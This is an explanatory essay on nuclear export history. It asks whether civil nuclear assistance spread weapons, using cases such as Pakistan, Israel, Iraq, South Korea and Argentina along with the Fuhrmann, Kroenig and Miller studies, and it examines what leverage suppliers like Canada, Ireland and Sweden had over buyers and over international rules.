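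### Pakistan's reactor and its centrifuges

Canadian General Electric built Pakistan a 137-megawatt CANDU reactor near Karachi, and Canada trained engineers to run it. Miller notes that the reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after Pakistan launched its weapons programme. It was under IAEA safeguards, but in 1981 the agency said it could not rule out a diversion without more surveillance equipment. Pakistan later accepted the equipment.

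After the Indian test, Canada asked Pakistan to accept full-scope safeguards. Pakistan refused, and at the end of 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel, heavy water and spare parts. Pakistan learned to make its own fuel and kept the reactor running.

Nobody has shown that plutonium from Karachi went into a weapon. The sale did give Pakistan engineers with experience of heavy water, which probably helped when it built its own plutonium reactor, outside safeguards, in the 1990s. It also gave Pakistan a reason to ask for more nuclear technology. According to Miller, Pakistan cited its energy programme to justify plants that could produce weapons material. Pakistan had little need for a large reprocessing plant, since it had only one small power station, but France agreed to sell it one, then pulled out in 1978 under American pressure.

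Pakistan's first weapons used enriched uranium instead, and the centrifuge designs came from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. In 1972 A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked on Urenco's centrifuges. He translated technical documents from German and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. After India's test he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. The Dutch had already become suspicious and moved him to less sensitive work by December 1975, when he went home with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Ruud Lubbers, then the economics minister, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him.

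Safeguards could not have caught A. Q. Khan, because he took no nuclear material. Stricter vetting might have kept him away from the centrifuge designs. Tighter export controls would at least have slowed Pakistan's purchases of components from European firms, since control lists did not yet cover many of the parts.

Pakistan needed Chinese help as well as the stolen designs. Kroenig writes that China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. He dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990. From 1987 to 2002, Pakistan and Khan passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig regards this as state policy because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported it.

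### French and Norwegian help to Israel

In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built Israel a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona. France also supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, dates this help to 1959–1965. Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967.

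The reactor needed heavy water, and Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes in 1959. Britain had bought this heavy water from Norway but no longer wanted it. Israel promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and gave Norway the right to inspect, which India's suppliers had not secured for CIRUS. Norway used that right once, in 1961, before the reactor had started. When Norway asked to inspect again in the 1980s, Israel refused. The two governments eventually agreed that Norway would take back about half of the heavy water.

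Regular visits by Norwegian inspectors might have shown that Israel was changing the fuel early, as a country making weapons-grade plutonium would. But the visits could not have stopped the programme, because France had knowingly supplied the rest of what Israel needed. American scientists toured Dimona several times in the 1960s, on dates agreed in advance, and did not find the underground reprocessing plant. Miller adds that American intelligence tended to underestimate Israel's progress throughout that decade.

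### France's reactor in Iraq

In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, that ran on weapons-grade uranium. Iraq had joined the NPT, so the IAEA inspected the site. Iraq could have tried to take the fuel for a bomb, or to make plutonium by placing natural uranium in the reactor. Inspectors would probably have noticed missing fuel quickly, since there was little of it to count. Undeclared natural uranium would have been harder to detect if Iraq had removed it between visits. Italy was meanwhile helping Iraq with reprocessing.

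In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had run, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Kroenig lists gas centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods among Iraq's failed attempts before it settled on separating the isotopes with magnets. German engineers who had worked on Urenco's centrifuges sold Iraq designs in the late 1980s, so Urenco's technology leaked a second time.

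American intelligence missed most of this because it was looking for a reactor. In a 1983 report quoted by Miller, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and thought that one would depend on Iraq obtaining a large reactor from abroad "fairly soon". Miller judges that by the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon.

Iraq's legal imports still gave it a potential source of bomb material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet reactor fuel before inspectors returned, but the war interrupted the work. The inspectors would have discovered the theft, but possibly only after Iraq had the material for a bomb.

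### Does civil nuclear help in general lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that these countries followed a general pattern. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to supply another country with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and more likely to end up with a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats.

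Fuhrmann's explanation is that civil help makes a bomb cheaper to build. A government that already has a reactor and trained physicists might therefore respond to a threat by building one when a country starting from nothing would not. He found the same effect for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He concluded that the United States and other large suppliers should reconsider whether to help at all.

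Critics can reply that governments may seek nuclear agreements because they already want a bomb. Sales of Canada's CANDU power reactors show how hard it is to tell which came first. By the classification Miller uses, five of the six countries that bought CANDUs sought nuclear weapons at some point, and the sixth, Romania, seriously considered them. Khazaeli lists dealings with such buyers among the contradictions in Canada's nuclear policy.

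Owning a CANDU may have tempted these governments to seek a bomb, or governments already interested in a bomb may have preferred a reactor that did not need foreign enriched fuel. The reactor cannot have been the cause in at least two cases, since China had tested a bomb decades before it bought its CANDUs, and South Korea began its weapons programme before it began building any power reactor. Fuhrmann's result on security threats fits either explanation, because a threatened government has more reason both to want a bomb and to acquire the technology for one.

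A signed agreement is also weak evidence of what a country received. Miller objects that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also on Miller's list of countries that sought nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann can count these five as countries that were offered civil help and wanted a bomb, while Miller counts them as countries that wanted one but had no energy programme. There have been so few weapons programmes that a disagreement over five countries can change the result.

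Fuhrmann addressed part of this objection by separating the agreements by type. Miller acknowledges that in Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012), nuclear energy agreements are still associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues had already debated the original article with Fuhrmann in the journal that published it (*Correspondence*, 2010).

### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

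Kroenig's own study covers only sensitive nuclear assistance, a much narrower range of exports. A state provides such assistance if it helps another country design or build a nuclear weapon, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. The category excludes reactors, uranium mining, fuel services and training in basic science. Kroenig included a transfer only if he had at least two sources for it.

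He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. France, Italy or West Germany helped seven of them. Neither Canada nor the United States appears as a supplier.

He measured whether a country acquired a weapon, meaning it either tested one or assembled one it could deliver. He used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a country is to acquire a weapon in a given year if it has not already done so. The model allowed for each country's wealth, industry, rivals, allies, political system and trade. Sensitive assistance raised the yearly risk by 711%, making it about eight times as high. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%.

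The smaller figure partly addresses the problem of reverse causation. All 18 governments were working on a bomb, and those that got sensitive help were still more likely to succeed. Kroenig also matched the recipients with similar countries that got no such help, and the estimated effect rose to nearly thirteen times. But matching only removes differences he could measure, and the data don't measure how determined a government was, which may affect whether a supplier chooses to help it.

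The eightfold figure is also very uncertain. Kroenig's margin of error runs from roughly twice the risk to 28 times, because only nine countries acquired weapons in the period and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The result holds if he removes any one of the three, but is no longer statistically significant if he removes two.

Kroenig also found that countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, though the result was statistically significant only in some versions of his model. He suggests that the NPT's bargain, in which countries give up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy, may be working. His result contradicts Fuhrmann's finding on reactors, and his analysis groups research reactors such as CIRUS with power stations, though the two may carry quite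 different risks.

India shows how much depends on such definitions. Despite CIRUS, Kroenig does not list India as a recipient of sensitive help, so his model treats it as a country that got the bomb without such help. He doesn't count Osirak as sensitive help either, and Iraq is on his list only because of help from Italy.

| Country | Sensitive help, by Kroenig's count | Power reactor built or under construction during the weapons programme, by Miller's count | Acquired weapons? |
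|---|---|---|---|
| India | None | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | France, from 1975 | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | France and China, from 1974 | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | France, from 1959 | No | Yes |
| Iraq | Italy, from 1976 | No | No |

Researchers also disagree about other questions concerning the spread of nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that six of thirteen quantitative studies linked the NPT to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Miller notes that researchers have identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, nearly twice the number of countries that have sought nuclear weapons since 1954.

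### Nuclear power stations

Miller looks only at nuclear energy programmes, which he defines as having a power reactor in operation or under construction. He leaves out research reactors because many countries with one never went on to build power reactors. To judge whether a country sought weapons, he uses a measure from the political scientist Christopher Way, based on important steps such as a decision by senior ministers or the development of technology with no other use.

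By these definitions, 28 countries had energy programmes and never sought weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seventeen countries have sought weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid. Ten of them had an energy programme at some point while seeking weapons, but the energy programme came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it began seeking weapons, and scholars doubt whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

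He then compared countries' annual chance of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. It was 0.17% for countries with an operating power reactor and 0.25% for the rest. If reactors under construction also count, the comparison reverses, with 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for the rest. Both comparisons rest on only fifteen new weapons programmes. In the second, four began in countries with energy programmes and eleven elsewhere, so a single doubtful case can change the rates substantially. Iran is a doubtful case because work on its power reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began.

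Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have power reactors and also more able to build bombs. Once Miller allowed for this, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by about 40%, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by seven. In seven of his nine models, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds, and none of the nine found a statistically significant effect in either direction. Miller concedes that these tests could easily miss a modest effect, but they give little support for a large one.

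Energy programmes did not clearly help countries to finish a bomb either. Among countries that tried to build one, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without (China, Israel and North Korea). The result depends partly on how North Korea is classified, because a consortium led by the United States briefly had a power reactor under construction there. If North Korea counts as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50% for countries with programmes and about 29% for those without.

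Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that other governments know this and respond. Energy programmes attract attention because they involve foreign suppliers, large buildings and usually inspectors. He checked this against 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of the assessments of countries with an energy programme and in 52% of the others. They overestimated it in 48% and 15% respectively. They were much more suspicious of countries with energy programmes, but hardly more accurate about them. Suspicion may be enough to bring pressure on a government. A country seeking weapons was more than three times as likely to be under American sanctions in a given year if it had an energy programme.

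Sanctions also hurt such a country more. In 2017, 31 countries operated nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors. South Korea was planning to rely heavily on nuclear power when the United States threatened to cut off its supplies in the 1970s. Canada also threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. South Korea and Taiwan both backed down, but the United States had also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid, and Miller accepts that those threats were a key reason they did so.

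The United States was not always willing to apply this pressure. It imposed no sanctions on France, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped building weapons.

Miller's result therefore describes power reactors under a system of inspections and threats that governments created because they feared those reactors. It does not show that suppliers could safely relax their rules. He worries that the threat of an American cut-off will weaken as buyers turn to Russia and other suppliers.

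Miller's result also does not cover nuclear latency of the kind Japan has. Twenty-one countries, including Canada, have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and fifteen of those countries had nuclear energy programmes. Miller considers this outcome imperfect but much better than actual weapons.

### Which exports carried the most risk?

The evidence that nuclear assistance spreads weapons is strongest for help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. Even so, only four of the twelve recipients of such help that Kroenig identifies have acquired weapons, counting North Korea, which first tested one in 2006. In the clearest cases the supplier acted knowingly. France knew Dimona could be used to build a bomb, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design. Kroenig finds that states are more likely to provide such help when they share an enemy with the recipient,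 when they are not much more powerful than it, and when a superpower cannot easily put pressure on them. He argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that the spread of nuclear weapons threatens powerful states more than weak ones, which would give a middle power less reason than a superpower to refuse a sale.

Research reactors that run on natural uranium and heavy water were also dangerous, although none of the three studies measures their effect separately. Fuhrmann groups them with every other kind of help, Kroenig excludes them from sensitive assistance, and Miller leaves them out. India and Israel both made their first plutonium in such reactors, without IAEA inspections. Taiwan had nearly the same reactor as India, but Taiwan's was inspected. Taiwan also imported fuel for its power stations and depended on American protection, and it never built a bomb. We can't tell from one pair of countries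 which of these differences mattered most.

Power stations carried less risk, provided the buyer relied on imported fuel and the supplier was prepared to withhold it. CANDU reactors ran on natural uranium, which gave Canada's customers some protection from a fuel cut-off. When Canada ended supplies to India and Pakistan, both kept their Canadian reactors running and continued working towards a bomb. Taiwan's light-water stations gave the United States much more leverage over Taiwan than Canada ever had over India.

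Designs and trained people were the hardest exports to control. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs doesn't count as an export in any of the three studies, because no government agreed to it. Kroenig names only France and China as Pakistan's suppliers, even though the designs came from a project run by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Pakistan later passed centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the studies probably understate how much of the danger came from middle powers.

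## What leverage did nuclear suppliers gain over buyers and over international rules?

Canada had uranium and reactors that other countries wanted, and after India's 1974 nuclear test it began to withhold them. It stopped uranium deliveries to the European Community and Japan for about a year and made South Korea ratify the NPT. But it lost a reactor order in Argentina to a rival that asked for weaker safeguards. Canada also urged other suppliers to adopt its conditions, but they did not agree to the main one until 1992. Ireland and Sweden had far less to sell, yet both influenced the international rules on nuclear weapons, usually by working out an idea before the superpowers were ready for it.

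### Canada's conditions of 1974 and 1976

Canada first tightened its terms on 20 December 1974. Khazaeli reproduces the list of required guarantees that the foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, presented to parliament after applying the new policy to Argentina. The buyer had to promise not to use Canadian supplies in any explosive, even a "peaceful" one, which closed the loophole India had used. The promise also covered whatever the buyer produced with those supplies, including plutonium formed in a Canadian reactor. The buyer needed Canada's consent to reprocess the material, enrich it to high levels or pass it to another country. Ottawa asked both existing and new customers to accept these terms.

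A country could obey all of these rules and still build a bomb with equipment from another supplier. Don Jamieson, MacEachen's successor, closed that gap on 22 December 1976. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977) reproduces the policy, which allowed countries without nuclear weapons to sign new contracts only if they had ratified the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. Canada would end nuclear shipments to any such country that exploded a nuclear device. Jamieson regretted that other suppliers had not agreed to the same rule, and said Canada would accept the commercial consequences of being "clearly ahead" of them.

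The 1976 rule exempted countries that already had nuclear weapons, so the United States, Britain and France could keep buying Canadian uranium if they promised not to use it in weapons. *Canada's Uranium Abroad*, by the anti-nuclear Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, argues that they could not keep this promise because their enrichment plants served military and civilian customers from the same stocks. Enrichment leaves behind more than 80% of the original uranium as depleted uranium, which weapons makers use in hydrogen bombs. Canada required the Soviet Union to send the depleted uranium on to the customer but trusted its allies not to use it in weapons.

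### The uranium embargo

Neither the European Community nor Japan would give Canada a veto over reprocessing, and after two years of talks Canada stopped deliveries to both. A Reuters report in The Press, *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord* (1977), dates the European halt to December 1976, while the Coalition dates both halts to January 1977. West Germany was soon in difficulty because it had a deadline for sending Canadian uranium to the Soviet Union, which enriched it for German reactors.

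France was the main obstacle to a settlement, although it was not an important customer. Uranium could move freely within the Community, so anything Canada sold to West Germany might end up in France, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. Canada therefore had to negotiate with Euratom, the Community's atomic energy body, rather than make a separate deal with West Germany.

Canada and Euratom settled in an exchange of letters on 16 January 1978, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978). Euratom promised that its members would not use Canadian material in weapons or any other explosive, and accepted IAEA verification and minimum standards for guarding the material. These obligations would last as long as the material existed. France could not use Canadian uranium in its own reactors until it had an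 agreement with the IAEA, but it could enrich or reprocess the uranium for other countries and send it back. Britain had up to 18 months from December 1976 to bring its own inspection agreement into force.

Canada gave way on reprocessing, allowing Euratom to reprocess Canadian uranium in any plant that its members were running or planning. Euratom only had to notify Canada in advance, naming the plant, the quantities and the intended use of the plutonium, and consult if necessary. In return, Canada broadly limited its shipments to Euratom's current needs, which made it harder for customers to build up a stockpile and withstand another embargo. This was an interim arrangement, and according to the Coalition, Canada dropped even case-by-case consultation in September 1980.

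Japan had a more practical complaint, that it sometimes could not satisfy both Canadian and American conditions on the same fuel. Both countries attached conditions because American plants enriched much of Japan's Canadian uranium. In November 1977 the two suppliers reached an interim agreement that gave Canada a say over uranium it sold through the United States, but did not fully solve the problem of double controls. A Reuters report in The Press, *Canadian uranium exports to resume* (1977), said the agreement cleared the way for shipments to Japan and Europe. Japan signed a revised agreement with Canada on 22 August 1978, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission.

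The embargo therefore lasted about a year. The Coalition says that deliveries to Europe resumed in July 1977, but that date is hard to reconcile with the November report. It also says that Japan accepted Canada's terms, whereas many saw the 1980 agreement with Europe as a capitulation. The Coalition believes that Canada never meant to stop selling, and that the safeguards Canada considered acceptable depended on whether the customer would stop buying.

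Canada obtained more than that assessment suggests, although the assessment is fair about reprocessing. The European promise covered all explosives, and no member could escape it by ending its contracts. The concession on reprocessing probably added little danger in Europe, because the Community's seven members without nuclear weapons had already accepted full-scope safeguards under the NPT. It did more damage as a precedent, since other customers could ask why Canada trusted Europeans with plutonium but not them. Canada was also under commercial pressure, because it exported about 85% of the uranium it mined and its European customers could buy from African mines instead.

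### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

South Korean President Park Chung Hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when he doubted that American protection would last. He planned to get plutonium by buying reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. The Canadian reactors would also run on fuel that Washington did not control.

At first Canada was eager to sell. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017) describes how Canadian negotiators offered South Korea a CANDU together with an NRX, the type of research reactor India had used. In August 1973 a Canadian ambassador asked why South Korea had signed the NPT but not ratified it. The acting foreign minister replied that the National Assembly had been busy, an unconvincing explanation because President Park controlled the assembly.

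After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada stopped offering South Korea an NRX research reactor alongside the CANDU power reactor, and demanded control over all future plutonium from the CANDU. Its ambassador hinted that a refusal would endanger a loan of about C$570 million. South Korea's nuclear research institute objected, but the government accepted within weeks. In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet considered the CANDU sale "too late to reverse", but decided to make it conditional on South Korea ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ambassador delivered this condition on 20 January 1975. Three days later Korean ministers recommended accepting it, and the National Assembly ratified the treaty on 19 March.

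Jang's dates make it unlikely that ratification was the result of American pressure, the usual explanation among historians. On 24 January the State Department told Canadian diplomats that it had not made ratification a condition of any of its own dealings with Seoul. Some accounts cite a resolution in the US Congress against a reactor loan, but a senator introduced it only on 7 March, the day Park approved ratification. American intelligence had also only just learned of the secret programme. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017) credits CIA officer Richard Lawless with discovering it early that year.

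Ratification did not stop the programme. South Korea signed a contract for the French plant on 12 April 1975, less than four weeks after the vote. The NPT allows reprocessing under inspection, and in September the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the plant. Because Canada had asked only for ratification, South Korea was legally bound not to build nuclear weapons but remained free to buy the equipment it would need to build them.

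Canada then tried to stop the French sale as well. In July, after questions in the Canadian parliament, Ottawa instructed its ambassador to raise the plant with Seoul, according to the US State Department's *ROKG/Canadian Negotiations on Nuclear Energy* (1975). Ottawa also delayed the agreement South Korea needed to receive the CANDU. Yu (2016), in *Park Chung-hee's Nuclear Development Program and the U.S. Foreign Policy*, finds that Canada led the early pressure and the United States took over when the Canadian talks deadlocked.

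The United States could threaten much more. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* outlined a warning that the plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly a loan for South Korea's second American reactor. It also suggested offering South Korea a part in a shared reprocessing plant for East Asia, if one were built. South Korea also depended on American troops.

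France's president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had his own reason to drop the sale. He wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's nuclear forces, Choi and Lee (2024) explain in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*. But cancelling the contract himself would anger the Gaullists in his government and France's atomic energy commission, which was promoting the sale. So he asked President Ford to make South Korea withdraw, and meanwhile withheld his approval. In December 1975 the French contractor told a visiting Korean official that Giscard was holding up the project. South Korea cancelled it the next month.

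US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and MacEachen agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network. They were too optimistic. The CIA later dated the suspension of the weapons programme to December 1976, and South Korea resumed building the necessary skills when President Carter planned to withdraw American troops.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Canada's doing. Choi and Lee give the United States a larger role than Jang does, and say that Canada dropped the NRX at American request. In a January 1976 State Department cable, an American official recounted telling a Korean counterpart that Canada acted for its own reasons and competed with the United States for reactor sales. He had an obvious diplomatic reason to say so, but the competition was real, and the Canadian cabinet had worried about losing the order to an American company. Canada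 probably secured ratification largely by itself, but it could not have stopped the French plant alone, because South Korea could have given up the CANDU and bought another American reactor.

### Argentina's second choice of supplier

Argentina also wanted reactors that ran on natural uranium, but it could buy them from West Germany as well as Canada. The two countries had competed for its first power reactor in the 1960s. The German company won by offering to finance the whole project, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina*. Canada won the next order, a CANDU at Embalse, and the contract took effect in April 1974, a few weeks before the Indian test.

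Canada spent almost two years renegotiating safeguards with Argentina. Argentina refused to join the NPT, and in 1975 its ambassador said publicly that every country should have the right to produce nuclear weapons. But in January 1976 Argentina accepted a ban on nuclear explosives, inspections and a Canadian veto over reprocessing. Khazaeli notes that Canada improved its financing terms to get these concessions.

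In 1979 Argentina invited bids for another reactor, Atucha II. Canada's foreign minister, Flora MacDonald, opposed a sale, while the trade minister, Robert de Cotret, argued that the CANDU industry needed the work. The cabinet compromised with a bid that required full-scope safeguards. Argentina instead chose a West German reactor and a Swiss heavy-water plant, which Khazaeli says cost more. Another Canadian minister put the loss to Canada at about C$800 million and thousands of jobs.

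West Germany did require safeguards. The IAEA agreement for Atucha II covered the station, its major components and any later plant that Argentina built with the transferred technology. But Argentina could keep other nuclear work outside inspection, which was valuable because it was then developing its own enrichment and reprocessing.

Safeguards were only one of the reasons Canada lost. De Cotret told parliament that Embalse was late and over budget and that Argentina did not want to rely on one supplier, but he conceded that full-scope safeguards had been essential to the decision. MacDonald had also criticised Argentina's human rights record at the United Nations while the bids were open.

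The United States could not rescue Canada's position this time. According to a 1983 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the Carter administration had pressed both Canada and West Germany not to sell to Argentina. The Reagan administration then approved the sale of 143 tonnes of American-made heavy water that belonged to West Germany. Argentina eventually accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities under an agreement with Brazil and the IAEA that took effect in March 1994. Dunlap attributes this to years of cooperation between Argentina and Brazil that began while both had military governments. Canada's refusal to compromise in 1979 probably contributed little.

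### When could a supplier change a buyer's behaviour?

| Buyer | What it wanted from Canada | Alternatives | Position of other sellers | What Canada obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Community | Uranium | African mines and existing stocks | Divided | Ban on explosive use, but no veto over reprocessing |
| Japan | Uranium | Other mines, but American enrichment | United States partly aligned with Canada | Stricter safeguards |
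| South Korea | A CANDU and a loan | American light-water reactors | United States aligned, France gave way | NPT ratification, then help in stopping the French plant |
| Argentina | A second heavy-water power station | West Germany and Switzerland | Willing to sell on easier terms | Nothing, and it lost the order |

A supplier had leverage when the buyer had few alternatives, would still need something after the first delivery, and faced the same demands from other sellers. South Korea met all three conditions. Canada was the only established exporter of the heavy-water power reactors South Korea was seriously considering, and the United States controlled its other reactors, their fuel and much of its defence. Argentina met none of the conditions and had its own uranium. The Coalition reports that the 23,000 CANDU fuel bundles Canada sent to Argentina in 1982 contained Argentine uranium,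 because Canadian policy prevented Canada from selling its own.

Agreement among sellers mattered most, because it largely determined how many alternatives a buyer had. Argentina had a choice because West Germany also bid, while South Korea lost an alternative when Giscard hesitated. Canada could argue for a common position but had little to offer a competitor in return for giving up a sale, whereas the United States could offer France missile technology. Timing also mattered, since Canada got its best terms from South Korea before delivering the reactor but had to reopen a signed contract with Argentina.

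A buyer's continuing need gave a supplier more leverage than a single large sale, but that leverage declined as buyers found other sources or learned to make things themselves. Canada had reason to expect concessions from the Europeans because they bought uranium every year, but they could change suppliers before the next contract. In April 1978, three months after the Canadian settlement, the Community also faced an American embargo under a new US law on nuclear exports, according to Papers Past's *Confidence on supply of uranium*. Repeated threats gave buyers a good reason to spread their purchases among several countries.

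### Ireland's resolutions and the NPT bargain

A supplier that asks more of buyers than its competitors do risks losing sales, so it gains from rules that apply to everyone. Ireland had no nuclear industry to protect when it began working on such rules. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. So many governments abstained that he withdrew his draft. He proposed revised resolutions in each of the next three years.

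The main difficulty was American nuclear weapons in Europe, which the United States wanted to keep on its allies' territory and the Soviet Union wanted above all to keep out of West German hands. The Soviet Union disliked an early Irish text because it allowed American deployments, and the United States abstained on the 1960 resolution because it might restrict them. The 1961 version asked nuclear states not to give others control of their weapons, and asked the rest not to make or acquire any. The United States could therefore station weapons abroad if it kept control of them. The General Assembly adopted this version unanimously, and the first two articles of the NPT follow much the same pattern.

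China's first test in 1964 and the prospect of a West German bomb did much more than Ireland to make the superpowers want a treaty. But Aiken kept the subject on the agenda for four years and found a formula both sides could accept, while his country gave up almost nothing. The superpowers recognised his work by inviting Ireland to sign first in 1968.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained over what they would get in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Mexico and others obtained stronger language on access to peaceful technology. They also secured Article VI, which requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Italy objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final version ran for 25 years before its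 members had to decide whether to extend it. Sweden pressed for a conference every five years to review how well the parties were keeping their promises.

These changes were real but uneven. Inspectors could check the promise not to build weapons, but Article VI set no deadline for disarmament and no number of warheads to dismantle. Mexico had wanted it to list specific disarmament measures. The superpowers accepted general wording because it committed them to little and they needed enough signatures to make the treaty worthwhile. That need gave their allies some freedom to delay. Jang notes that Australia took almost three years to ratify after signing, and that West Germany and Japan waited until the mid-1970s.

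The 25-year limit gave the non-nuclear states one more chance to bargain, in 1995. Canada led the campaign to extend the treaty indefinitely and gathered more than a hundred co-sponsors. In return for the extension, the nuclear states accepted a set of principles that included completing a nuclear test ban by 1996. Canada's submission to the United Nations (2005) cites another of these principles to support its demand for full-scope safeguards. But once the members extended the treaty indefinitely, none of them could threaten to let it expire.

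### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Canada could also use the NPT as a convenient test for its customers, as it did with South Korea. To make other sellers apply the same test, Canada joined the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan in private talks that began in London in 1975. These seven countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Canada wanted suppliers to require full-scope safeguards. At the group's meeting in September 1975, France instead proposed what it called project safeguards, which would cover only sensitive items that a supplier had sold. Choi and Lee describe how American diplomats worked to keep France in the group. At the end of the year, the seven agreed on guidelines that asked suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but did not ban such sales or require full-scope safeguards.

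In April 1977 Canada tried again, proposing to turn the guidelines into a binding declaration, partly by replacing "should" with "shall", according to *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British government file. The other members did not agree. By early 1978 the group had grown to fifteen members and had published its guidelines, but they were still voluntary. A year later, West Germany used the freedom this gave it in its dealings with Argentina.

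The Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a common condition of supply in 1992, sixteen years after Canada had adopted them alone. The United States had required them by law since 1978, but that was not enough to persuade the Europeans. West Germany changed its policy in 1990 and France in 1991. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War made lenient export rules hard to defend. Canada had given the others a tested policy to copy, but evidence that its example changed their minds is hard to find, and Canadian companies bore the cost in the meantime.

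### Sweden and seismic monitoring

Sweden gained influence over a different rule, a ban on nuclear testing, by offering expertise instead of refusing exports. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, largely because the United States wanted to verify a ban by inspecting suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union regarded frequent inspections as spying.

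Seismology offered a way to reduce the number of inspections. An underground explosion sends vibrations through the earth, and seismologists can locate the source by comparing when the vibrations reach several stations. They then have to determine whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake. Explosions push outwards in every direction almost instantly, whereas most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault. An earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion that sends equally strong waves through the earth's interior. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than anyone could drill. Small explosions are the hardest to identify, because their surface waves may be too weak to measure at long range.

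No country could detect underground nuclear tests well from its own territory alone, so the superpowers needed other countries' seismic stations. Sweden proposed an international exchange of seismic data in the 1960s and built an observatory at Hagfors. It was well placed to lead because FOA, the defence agency that had once planned a Swedish bomb, employed scientists who understood nuclear tests. Canada had a large array of instruments at Yellowknife, set up with Britain, and Norway built another with American support.

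In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts to design a global monitoring system. The group did not have to decide whether to ban nuclear tests, so governments that disagreed about a ban could all take part. Swedish scientists chaired the group for its whole existence. Its first report, in 1978, recommended a network of about 50 stations. In 1984 the group ran a large trial in which stations in 37 countries shared brief measurements, such as arrival times and wave strengths. In a second trial in 1991, stations exchanged full recordings, which let analysts in different countries check one another's conclusions.

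For most of this period, there was no treaty that could use the group's work. Talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ended in 1980 without a result, and the Reagan administration did not want a comprehensive ban. Treaty negotiations began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Washington and Moscow had stopped testing. The diplomats could use a monitoring design that experts had been improving for 18 years. The group's last trial, which began in 1995, became a prototype for the treaty's monitoring system, although the United States ran the data centre and paid for most of it.

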